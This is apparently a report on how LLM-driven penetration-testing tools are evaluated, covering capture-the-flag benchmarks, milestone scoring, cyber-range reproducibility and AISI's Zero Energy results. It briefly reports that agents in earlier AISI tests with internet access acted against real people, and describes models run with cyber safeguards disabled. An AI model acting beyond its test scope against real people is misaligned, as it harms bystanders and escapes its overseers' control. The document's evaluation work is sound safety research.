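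A tool's precision also depends on the proportion of files that are malicious. About half the labeled families in this test were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, ModelAudit's rates would produce about 920 false alarms for each real detection. Lan and colleagues warn against reading their precision figures as forecasts for real use. Their files were also all synthetic and limited to two related formats.

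Penetration-testing tools are harder to mark this way because a network isn't divided into separate items that are each either flawed or sound. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid the problem by scoring only whether the tool obtained the flag. The tool can then report any number of nonexistent flaws without losing marks, although a customer would have to check each one. Benchmark designers could measure false alarms by adding repaired copies of their targets, where the correct result is to report no flaws.

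### Lessons from testing defences

Researchers had trouble with artificial test environments long before language models. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The laboratory generated artificial traffic modelled on that of an air force base and inserted attacks at known times. It could therefore test every system on the same traffic and check the results against an exact record of the attacks.

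In 2000 the computer scientist John McHugh objected that the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Three years later, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that the simulation had left artifacts in the attack traffic. Each packet of network data carries a counter that limits how far it can travel, and in the 1999 data some values of this counter appeared only in attack traffic. A detector could score well by learning those values, but they would not help it detect attacks on a real network. The data are now far too old to represent current traffic, but researchers continued to use a dataset derived from them, KDD Cup 1999, for more than two decades.

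In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many fields but was rarely used in practice to detect intrusions. They argued, among other things, that synthetic environments oversimplify how adversaries behave, and Happe and Cito apply this argument to LLM-driven attack tools. Sommer and Paxson also wanted evaluators to explain why a system got its results, since a good score may come from a quirk of the data. An attack tool could benefit from similar quirks. For example, if only one machine on a practice network runs unusual software, the tool needs little skill to choose its target.

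The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use. Since 2018 it has also tested commercial defence products by imitating known attack groups. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but gives no overall scores, rankings or ratings. Readers can decide which steps matter to them, as with the profiles of maturity levels described earlier, but vendors can also pick the figures that make them look best, and many have announced that they "won". In 2024 MITRE added a test of false alarms, because a product that raised an alert about everything would otherwise have looked excellent. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne stayed out of the 2025 round, so readers cannot use its results to compare the whole market.

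MITRE can list the steps in advance because its own staff carry out the attack. In a test of an attack tool, the tool chooses the steps, so the evaluator has to recognise progress along routes nobody planned.

### What researchers have tested attack tools on

Happe and Cito's review is the most detailed account of how researchers tested the first generation of LLM attack tools. They started from surveys found through Google Scholar and followed references to further papers. They included English-language papers from 2023 to May 2025 that described both a working prototype and a documented testbed. This produced 19 papers on 18 prototypes, since two papers covered the same one. Happe and Cito then sorted the papers' methods into themes and discussed the themes with two professional penetration testers.

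Ten of the papers built a testbed from scratch, and seven assembled one from existing capture-the-flag tasks. Only one, on a tool called VulnBot, reused benchmarks that other researchers had published, so few of the results were directly comparable. The testbeds had between 1 and 200 tasks, with a median of 15, and all but two testbeds had the tool attack one machine at a time.

Every paper reported whether the tool completed each task, but evaluations of only 6 of the 18 prototypes tracked intermediate steps, and they had no shared definition of a step. One group had human testers read the logs afterwards and match the tool's actions to ATT&CK. The PentestGPT team sorted actions into ten broad categories based on NIST's guide. Others wrote a list of required steps before the experiment, sometimes from published solutions.

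A success rate is easier to interpret with a baseline. Some papers compared their tools with human testers or published human solutions, and seven compared them with earlier LLM prototypes, usually PentestGPT. Others used conventional programs such as ZAP, which scans web applications. Happe and Cito point out that ZAP's baseline scan stops after one minute by default, too soon to cover a target properly. A new tool could beat that scan and still be worse than ZAP with sensible settings.

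Several testbeds also lacked a complete list of their weaknesses. One paper that used Metasploitable2, a practice machine, listed fewer kinds of flaw than the machine contains, so the paper reported the wrong share of flaws found by its tool. GOAD, the practice network on which Happe and Cito ran Cochise, has dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. An evaluator can count the accounts and machines that a tool takes over but cannot calculate what share of the weaknesses it found.

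The review covers papers only up to May 2025, so its figures don't describe current benchmarks.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and a penetration tester's job

Happe and Cito's strongest criticism is that capture-the-flag benchmarks mix the work of different specialists. Security researchers look for new flaws, and many of them take programs apart and write exploits. Penetration testers more often look for incorrect settings and exploit known flaws. The benchmarks also include cryptography and forensics, the analysis of evidence after an attack, which companies usually give to other specialists. A model that is very good at cryptographic puzzles could therefore score high without being much use to a penetration tester.

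Many professional tests also start from an "assumed breach", in which the tester already has access to the company's network. The tester might take over one user's account, use it to reach a server, and find a password there that gives access to another machine. Most capture-the-flag tasks cover only one of these steps or keep the whole chain on one machine.

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) adds that such tasks often contain clues, usually offer only one service to attack, and rarely require the player to intercept network traffic. None of the testbeds in Happe and Cito's review had a defender who responded to the attack, and most left out ordinary activity that some attacks depend on, such as users logging in. Real exploits can also behave unpredictably. The EternalBlue exploit for Windows, for example, often fails and sometimes crashes its target, which may prevent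 the rest of the attack.

The case for capture-the-flag tasks is better than this list suggests. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) accept in *Cybench* that some tasks are toy puzzles, but say others closely simulate professional hacking, and they included tasks based on flaws in real software. Penetration testers report using what they learned from these exercises in their work. In their paper on why LLMs do well at penetration testing, Happe and Cito suggest a reason these lessons carry over. Over 90% of the 1,000 largest global companies use Microsoft's Active Directory to manage user accounts, so similar mistakes recur across companies, and much of the job is recognising them.

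This shows that the exercises teach people something useful, but it doesn't show that a model's score predicts its performance at work. A person who can solve a difficult puzzle can usually also keep notes, stay within the permitted targets and notice when a plan has stopped working. A model may be able to solve the puzzle without having those other abilities. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence for AI tools. Ideally, they would run the same tools on puzzles and on realistic networks, and check whether the tools that do better on the puzzles also do better on the networks.

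### Partial credit

If most tools fail a long, realistic attack, scoring it only as a success or failure gives very little information. Dividing the attack into milestones addresses this by allowing partial credit.

Gioacchini and colleagues' benchmark, AutoPenBench, has 22 exercises of the kind used in security courses and 11 tasks based on real flaws published between 2014 and 2024. Each task has a list of detailed milestones, grouped into broader stages. In one of the easiest exercises, the tool must:

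1. find the target machine;
2. identify its remote-login service;
3. discover a weak password;
4. log in;
5. notice that the account has excessive permissions;
6. use them to take control;
7. read the flag;
8. submit it.

The progress rate is the fraction of milestones the tool reaches. GPT-4o compares the tool's log with each milestone, and people can correct its mistakes.

In the 2024 results, which are now dated, an agent using GPT-4o solved 21% of the 33 tasks on its own. A similar agent solved 64% when a person divided the work into smaller jobs and commented on progress. Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025) report the same figures in *AutoPenBench*, the later conference version, and consider the first too low for commercial use. The 64% measures the person and the agent together, so it cannot be compared with the score of a tool that works alone.

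The milestones showed where the agent working alone had failed. It found the target in all 11 tasks based on real flaws, but gathered enough detail about the software in only 55% of them. When it did, it chose a suitable exploit 83% of the time, yet it completed only one task. A developer who saw only that success would not know that the agent needed to investigate the target more thoroughly before attacking. In one cryptography exercise, the agent recovered the secret key but left off the last two characters of the flag. Pass-or-fail marking scores that attempt zero, the same as an attempt that never found the machine.

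*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on partial credit. Its benchmark, DeepRed, runs ten models on ten challenges, three times each, with at most 60 steps per run. In preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag on any challenge, so pass-or-fail marking would have given them all zero. On average, the best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints, four others completed 20–22%, and the weakest completed 5%. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to repeat failed commands or start again.

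These figures don't show the limit of what AI can do. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a fairly low price, gave all ten models they tested the same general-purpose harness, and capped the number of steps. Stronger models have since completed whole cyber ranges in AISI's tests.

Someone has to decide whether a tool has reached each milestone. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people grade 60 logs, with two grading each log, and the graders agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78. To save time, the researchers also used one language model to summarise each log and another to grade the summary. The best of twelve pairings agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.72. Its agreement on new logs may be somewhat lower, because the researchers used the same human grades to choose it. Every pairing that used Grok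 4.1 Fast for the summaries had a negative kappa, which means worse agreement than chance.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on how finely the designer divides the task. In the AutoPenBench exercise above, a tool that logs in and then gets stuck has reached four of the eight milestones, so it scores 50% without finding the excessive permissions that would give it control of the machine. If the designer had combined the first two milestones, the same attempt would score 43%. AutoPenBench's tasks have between 3 and 13 detailed milestones, so a single step can be worth a third of one task and a thirteenth of another. Progress rates are useful for comparing tools on the same tasks, but 50% progress doesn't mean that a tool is halfway to being able to carry out the attack.

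### Testing each stage separately

Another way to find where a tool fails is to test each stage of an attack separately, giving the tool the correct answers for the earlier stages. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides penetration testing into six stages: collecting information, gathering possible weaknesses, discarding those that don't apply, deciding what to attack next, writing an exploit, and repairing an exploit that fails. It doesn't score the first stage, because standard programs do most of that work. The benchmark has 346 tasks based on 12 vulnerable web systems. Three experts attacked each system independently, and a panel of five checked and merged their solutions.

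Nine models did worst at choosing the next attack and at writing working exploits. Their errors often had specific causes. For example, about half the errors in discarding weaknesses came from misreading version numbers. Models wrongly excluded a program's version from a range written in mathematical symbols but got it right when the same range was written in words. A developer could fix this in the harness without changing the model, but could not have found it from an overall success rate.

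Yang and colleagues also ran the five scored stages in sequence, using GPT-4o, and replaced more and more of the early results with the experts' answers:

| Expert answers supplied | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| List of weaknesses | 50% |
| List of weaknesses, with irrelevant ones removed | 53% |
| The same, plus which weakness to attack next | 67% |

The researchers conclude that the decision about what to attack brought the largest improvement, but their own figures show a larger gain from the list of weaknesses (19 percentage points) than from that decision (14). The stages affect one another, so the gains might differ if the researchers supplied the answers in another order. Even with expert guidance on all three of these stages, the tool still failed a third of the time, which suggests that exploit writing is a serious weakness of GPT-4o, now an old model.

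The stage scores are hard to compare because each stage is measured differently. Yang and colleagues score the list of weaknesses by its overlap with the experts' list, the choice of attack by a rank correlation, and exploits by the share that work. The averages for these stages were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.26. A correlation of 0.25 is weak on a scale from −1 to 1, while 0.26 means that about one exploit in four succeeded. Their overall average of 0.41 across the stages therefore has no clear meaning.

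### Hints and missed alternatives

A list of steps written in advance assumes one route, so the evaluator may miss the progress of a tool that takes another. In Happe and Cito's example, the expected solution names a program called cme, but a newer model uses its successor, nxc. A grader that checks for the old name would miss a successful step. They recommend defining milestones by results, such as "has access to an ordinary user's account". AutoPenBench words its milestones generally to allow for different routes, and DeepRed's automatic grader checks outcomes.

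This accounts for different programs, but some attacks also pass through different intermediate states. Suppose a machine has a guessable password and a faulty web page that gives direct control. A tool that uses the web page would skip the milestone for logging in. If it captures the flag, the evaluator can award full marks. If it fails just before the end, it may receive less credit than a tool that guessed the password and got no further.

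Al-Kaswan and colleagues took DeepRed's checkpoints from published solutions, which may describe only one of several routes. They say that each of their ten challenges has a single route, and that a challenge with several should have a separate list of checkpoints for each. PentestEval has a similar problem, because if a model reported a real weakness that was missing from the experts' list, it would count as a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have overlooked some attack paths, although none of the models found one.

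Milestones can also help the tool if it sees them. Cybench offers a mode in which the tool answers a series of questions before it looks for the flag. In one task, the second question asks which file contains a flaw in the login check. The third names that file and asks about a faulty operator in it. GPT-4o got the second question wrong, answered the third correctly, and went on to find the flag.

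Zhang and colleagues reported three measures, and in their 2024 results a different model led on each:

| Model | Tasks solved without questions | Tasks solved with questions | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

These models are long out of date, and with one attempt at each of 40 tasks, a single task is worth 2.5 points. But the table still shows why a publication must state which measure it used. The models had 15 steps for a whole task without questions and 5 steps for each question with them, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. AutoPenBench and DeepRed give partial credit without hints by tracking milestones from the log after a run.

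### Short tasks or long ones

Small, separate tasks are easier to repeat. The designer can plant one flaw, document it completely, and reset the target after each attempt. A failure also has fewer possible causes. Happe and his colleagues first tested a tool on a practice machine with many flaws, but the tool kept using the same easy ones, so they learned nothing about the others. They replaced that machine with a set of machines that each had a single type of flaw. Short tasks are also cheap. One run of DeepRed's ten models on its ten challenges cost about $70 in April 2026. Evaluators can run dozens of short tasks in the time one large network takes, so one lucky result matters less.

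Long tasks test abilities that short ones leave out. The tool has to choose between targets, remember what it has found, recover from mistakes, and combine weaknesses that are harmless individually. Its scores on short tasks therefore don't reliably predict its success on a long attack. If an attack had ten necessary steps and a tool succeeded at each 90% of the time, independently, it would complete the attack about 35% of the time. The figure would rise to about 58% if the network offered two such routes and the tool tried both, but it would fall again if an early mistake could crash a server that both routes needed. Short tasks don't measure how often a tool finds a second route or causes such a crash.

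The choice of test should depend on the claim the score has to support. Short tasks provide good evidence of whether a new version of a model is better or worse at a particular skill, such as writing exploits for web applications. A claim that a tool can replace part of a professional penetration test needs results from networks with several machines, ordinary users and, preferably, defenders. Evaluators will have fewer of these results, and other laboratories will find them harder to repeat, but even many precise results from short tasks cannot replace them.

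## Building a test environment that others can rebuild

Tests on realistic networks are hard to repeat because so many details affect whether an attack succeeds. One missing software update, or one rule about which machines may connect to each other, can decide the result. A second laboratory checking a score therefore needs either a copy of the original network or a description complete enough to rebuild it. Three of the testbeds in Happe and Cito's review came with only a coarse description, such as the classes of attack they covered, which is not enough to rebuild a network.

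### What the description has to fix

| Condition | What to record | How a difference could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | Every operating system, program and update | An update may remove a flaw that the attack needs |
| Network layout | The machines and the permitted connections between them | An extra connection may open a shortcut |
| Accounts | Users, passwords and permissions | A tool may guess one password but not another |
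| Background activity | Scheduled jobs and simulated users, with their timing | Some attacks need another user to be active |
| Defences | Products, settings, and whether anyone responds to alerts | The same product may block an attack or only record it |
| Internet access | The outside sites that the tool can reach | The tool may look up instructions or download programs |
| Starting position | The first machine and any login details supplied | The tool may skip the hardest part of the attack |
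| Time limit | Maximum hours, and any cap on steps or tokens | A slow success may count as a failure |
| Reset procedure | How the tester restores the network after each run | A run may benefit from changes that an earlier run made |

Some of these conditions don't appear on a network diagram, so testers can easily forget to report them. Suppose a simulated employee logs in every three hours and an attack depends on that login. If each run lasts two hours and starts at a random time, the login will occur in about two out of three runs, however capable the tool is. Testers can remove this variation by restarting the employee's schedule at the beginning of each run.

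A time limit alone is also inadequate, because the same model may produce text faster on one day than on another. A token budget limits the amount of text more exactly, so a careful description gives both limits.

*The Offensive Frontier*, from the consultancy Booz Allen, describes a score for how far a model gets through an attack on an Active Directory network, starting both with and without login credentials. The score is based on network traffic and machine logs, so it doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

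Even a single laboratory may change its test conditions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in some earlier cyber tests but tightened the controls after agents acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Anyone comparing AISI's scores from before and after that change needs to know which conditions applied.

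### Containers, virtual machines and build scripts

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it on the host computer's kernel. Each container image has a digest, a short code calculated from its contents, so two laboratories can compare digests to confirm that they have the same image. Containers start quickly and take up little space, which suits benchmarks with dozens of small Linux targets.

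However, the image doesn't include the kernel, so the same container may behave differently on two host computers. Happe and Cito add that containers effectively rule out Windows targets and are unsafe for targets with kernel flaws, because an attack on the kernel would also be an attack on the host.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel, and it can run Windows. A tester can save its complete state as a snapshot and restore it after each run. But a snapshot doesn't record how the machine was built, so a second laboratory may be unable to tell an intended weakness from a mistake. Snapshots of a large network also take up a lot of space, and they may contain commercial software that the first laboratory has no right to share. The rules that connect the machines are often stored outside the snapshots.

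Virtual machines also leave out physical equipment and people. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power generation system that the SANS Institute, a training body, prepared for Nato's annual Locked Shields exercise. The system had close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines, and 16 teams were to defend it against live attacks. Another laboratory would have to buy the same devices to rebuild it, and could not repeat the test with the same defenders from the same starting point, because they would remember the previous attack.

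Build scripts automatically create the machines, install the software and add the accounts. Other researchers can read them, find mistakes and change one setting at a time, none of which is easy with a snapshot. Their main weakness is that they usually download software from elsewhere. A script that installs the latest version of a web server may build a vulnerable target in March and a repaired one in October. Naming an exact version prevents this only while that version is still available to download. Happe and Cito recommend that testbeds or their build instructions be available offline, and a laboratory can go further by storing every package its scripts need.

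The safest option is to keep the scripts that show how the network was made, stored packages so that the scripts still work, and snapshots in case they don't. The second laboratory then has to check that its copy behaves like the original. It can try every connection that the layout forbids and follow a known attack route from beginning to end. If the range has no planted route, the laboratory can't follow one until someone has solved the range.

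### Hosted exercise platforms

Researchers can use an online exercise platform such as Hack The Box or TryHackMe instead of building a test environment. These platforms are convenient and other teams can use them, but the operator controls the target. According to Happe and Cito, operators don't guarantee that software versions will stay the same, and they typically don't publish build instructions. Hack The Box also restricts its retired machines to premium accounts.

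If one tool solves a hosted task in January and another fails it in June, the operator may have updated the target in between. Neither team can check by inspecting the target's history or rebuilding the January version. Running both tools in the same week makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to repeat it a year later.

A contract could solve part of this problem. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the US security company that helped build AISI's ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones, and hosting with a service agreement. A customer could ask for a frozen version and a record of every change, since a paid range may otherwise be as unstable as a free one.

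### Zero Energy

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range at the time. The range was meant to test whether a model could find and use an attack path by itself in a company network whose designers had not planted one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, contained an intentional path.

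AISI built the range with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with three separate Active Directory systems for corporate, management and research use. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The models started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering one specific secret, so a program could check whether a run had succeeded.

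AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12, with one cut short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that both models solved the range in "every completed run". Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that "completed" excludes one GPT-6 Astra run, which was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate from 100% to 92%.

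Leaving out the lost run is reasonable, because a broken test gives little evidence about the model. But a second laboratory needs to know the rule for excluding runs, preferably one that AISI chose before it saw the results. An attack tool can crash servers itself, and a tester who called every crash an infrastructure problem would hide some of the tool's failures. Outages are also more likely to interrupt long runs, so if a laboratory lost many runs this way, the median time of the remaining runs would tend to be too low. Losing one run in twelve makes little difference here.

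Press coverage often gave a time other than the median. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* makes clear that this was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A laboratory that repeated the test once should expect closer to 15 hours. The costs will be harder to reproduce because OpenAI can change its prices, so the median of 73.1 million tokens is a better figure to compare.

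Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Half of the twelve runs must have taken about 15 hours or more, and none took less than five, so AISI could not have fitted all twelve into four days by running them one after another. It must therefore have run several copies of the network at once, which is good evidence that it can rebuild its own range, but not that others can.

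Another laboratory would also need the same model. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the public versions refuse some of the requests such a test involves. Even with all the build files for Zero Energy, the laboratory could not reproduce the result without OpenAI's cooperation.

### How Zero Energy's limits affect the claim

AISI concluded that the models could compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. Several features of the range limit this conclusion.

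AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system. The protections didn't work well with nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Happe and Cito had warned that a test loses realism when its builders disable defences to suit the simulation. The network still had other strong protections, but a company that uses Credential Guard can't assume that the result applies to its own network. It isn't known how many of the 23 successful runs Credential Guard would have stopped. AISI could find out whether it matters by running the test again on computers that support it.

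The range also had no human defenders. Its security software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated the alerts. In a real company, someone might have time to notice a median attack of 15 or 43 hours and disconnect the affected machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. They measure whether a model can find a way through the network, but not whether it can avoid detection. AISI could provide some evidence about detection without hiring defenders by publishing how many alerts each run caused and when the first one came.

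The router error affects the claim most. AISI intended the models to break into an outer machine before they could reach the protected internal services, but a wrong setting in the range's router let them reach those services directly from their starting machine. They still had no login details, but AISI accepts that they started from assumed compromise. The result doesn't show that either model could have broken in from outside.

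It does show what they could do after an initial breach, which is useful because many professional penetration tests start there. The comparison between the three models is also still valid if they all ran on a network with the same error, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it would have had the same advantage.

The error shows why repeated runs cannot validate a test environment. Every copy built from the same faulty instructions has the same fault, so 12 successes out of 12 can consistently measure something the tester didn't intend. Reviewing the design may not reveal the fault either. Diario TI reports that the NCSC found no complete route to the target in the design, and that AISI's own review missed the router setting. A sound design can still become a faulty network if one machine is misconfigured. Trying each forbidden connection on the finished range would have been a more direct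 check.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes will make it a different test, so a fair comparison with older models will require rerunning them.

The test was also limited because the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Its software was last updated before September 2026, so fixes for some of its flaws may already have been available by the time of the test. In other ways, Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, which accumulate old equipment and forgotten accounts. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

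AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. That is fair for what the models can do on Zero Energy, but it would be wrong to treat the success rate as a floor for attacks on real companies, because the router error and the missing protection both made the task easier.

Some coverage also claimed more than the test can support. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the results show the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But AISI reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models later. Mythos Preview's published successes came from other ranges. The magazine's conclusion may well be right, but confirming it would require testing all the models on the same network.

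### Tests on real software

Building a simulated company takes months, and its builders may make mistakes that no real company would. Testers can avoid some of these problems by using real products as targets. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, uses current software and hardware in its FrontierCyber benchmark. Each challenge has a goal that the tester can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Success may require finding a new flaw or exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

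Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
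| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Using one snapshot makes the comparison between the models much stronger, because neither benefited from a change in the targets. The difficulty labels look less reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and apart from its zero on Elite, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on Easy ones. The differences for GPT-5.6 Sol are small enough to be chance, but a buyer still shouldn't assume that solving 39% of Hard challenges shows more skill than solving 30% of Medium ones. Outsiders can't investigate why the scores don't follow the labels without seeing the challenges.

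Irregular has a good reason to withhold them. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system, a browser and a mobile device. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the products, and describes them only in general terms because some may still be present in systems in use. It does disclose that it disabled the browser's sandbox for the test. The sandbox confines the damage from a flaw, so the browser flaw alone would not be enough for a complete attack on a browser with ordinary settings. As with Credential Guard in Zero Energy, readers need to know about the missing protection to interpret the success.

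Repairs create a lasting problem for anyone who wants to repeat the test. Suppose a database company fixes the flaw that GPT-6 Astra found. A laboratory that uses the new version is setting a different task, which may be much harder. If it keeps the old version, the target stays the same, but the company may have published a description of the flaw and its repair. A later model could then recognise the flaw that GPT-6 Astra had to discover. Phones and online services are harder to preserve than a database, because their makers can require updates or change the service itself.

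The same thing happens when an organisation tests its own systems. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to look for wrong settings in a staging copy of its research platform, separate from the live one. It found and fixed several real problems, which made the platform safer. But a more capable model tested there afterwards would have fewer faults to find and might score worse.

Testing on real software also doesn't settle what "hardened" means. Irregular says the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI reports that the same model compromised a hardened network. Both can be true, since one concerns individual products and the other a network with many possible weak points. But the descriptions are not detailed enough to compare the two targets' defences.

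### Publishing a test or keeping it private

If AISI published everything about Zero Energy, other laboratories could rebuild it, look for mistakes and repeat the runs. But AI companies could also train their models on it, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that discuss it, and the models' later successes might then come from memory. This risk is greatest once someone publishes a full solution. For a range like this, a full solution could also help real attackers.

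Keeping the range private protects the test but leaves outsiders dependent on AISI's word. The public knows about the router error because AISI found and disclosed it. Outside researchers could not have found it from the success rates. The owner of a range that takes five months to build also has a practical reason to keep it private, since publishing it might make it useless for future tests.

Publishing the build files lets outsiders check a result most thoroughly. It works best for teaching, comparing harnesses around the same model, and finding faults in the test. A canary, a unique marker in the files, can help researchers later detect whether a model was trained on them, but it can't prevent the training.

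Happe and Cito suggest randomising usernames, machine names, passwords and file paths each time someone builds the testbed, as a partial defence against memorisation. A model then gains nothing from having memorised a password, but it still has an advantage if it has memorised the route through the network, which stays the same. Randomisation can also change the difficulty by accident. For example, a task that depends on guessing a password may become impossible if the script generates one that isn't on any list of common passwords. Builders should choose the random values from a tested set and record the seed, the number from which the script generates them, so that another laboratory can recreate the same version.

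A third possibility is for several trusted laboratories to hold private copies. NIST has published results for the open-weight model Kimi K3 on AISI's range The Last Ones, which suggests that government bodies can share such tests without making them public. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Every additional holder makes a leak more likely, and the laboratories need to agree on how to handle updates. Identical copies also have the same faults, so a second laboratory with a perfect copy of Zero Energy would probably have reproduced the Astra results, including the router error.

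An independent rebuild from a written specification is more likely to expose that kind of mistake. In ACM's terms, this moves from reproducing the result towards replicating it. If the second team configured the router as specified, its models would have to get past the outer machines first. Any difference in the results would then give both teams a reason to compare their networks. The disadvantage is that the second team might also need months to build its network.

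An outside audit is cheaper. The auditor can inspect the build files, test the running network and read the logs, then publish the findings without revealing the solution. To be useful, the audit has to cover the finished network as well as its design. The auditor shouldn't have helped build the network, and shouldn't depend on the company whose model is being tested. Readers still have to trust the auditor, but they no longer have to rely only on the laboratory that produced the score.

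A laboratory could combine these methods by keeping its current range private, giving a copy to one other laboratory, and paying for an audit before the first run. When it replaces the range, it could publish the old one with its scripts and logs, after removing anything that would endanger real systems. Outsiders could then rebuild the old range and see how carefully the laboratory works, although they might still miss a fault in the new one.

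## How much results vary from run to run

Results vary from run to run even when the test network is identical. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The more results vary, the more runs a tester needs to get a meaningful score.

### Where the variation comes from

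Some of the variation comes from the way language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely option. At a temperature of 0, it should always pick the most likely one. However, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results won't be fully deterministic even at 0.

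A small difference early in an attack can change the rest of it, and a long attack has many points where this can happen. Erdem's target ignored the "ping" messages that scanning programs use to check whether a machine is on, so a scan could report that the machine seemed to be down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped there in 8 of 100 runs. It got further in the other 92 and broke into every service on the machine in 85 of them.

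Timing can also change the results. Erdem's harness stopped any command after five minutes, and attempts to copy a whole database often ran into that limit. A command that finishes just before the limit in one run may be cut off in the next, which gives the model different output to work from. Files left over from earlier runs can also affect timing. In 398 of Erdem's 400 runs, a database-testing program reused results it had stored during a previous run. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps, so it probably did little harm here, though it could have decided some runs under a tighter time limit.

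Most tools also reach their model over the internet, through its provider. If the provider's servers are overloaded, the run may end for a reason unrelated to the model's skill.

### Four hundred runs against one target

Erdem, an independent researcher, published the most thorough measurement of this variation as a preprint in May 2026. Happe and Cito had found that earlier studies usually ran each model between 1 and 10 times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately vulnerable services: a web shop whose database accepted commands typed into a search, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a list of login details. All four models had the same prompt, harness and 25-step limit, but two harness settings differed between models. A run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three services.

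| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 gave up early, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Provider errors cut 39 short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 reached the step limit, 21 declared the job finished too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 52 declared the job finished too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 reached the step limit |

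A small study could easily have missed these differences. Suppose the true success rates are 85% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-4o-mini. If a researcher ran each model once, both would succeed or both would fail about 54% of the time. With five runs each, GPT-4o-mini would equal or beat Gemini in about one study out of four.

GPT-4o-mini's 23 failures at the step limit might have become successes with more steps, so its success rate without the limit could be anywhere from 56% to 79%. More steps would have made little difference to qwen, a small model that usually stopped because it treated the task as finished.

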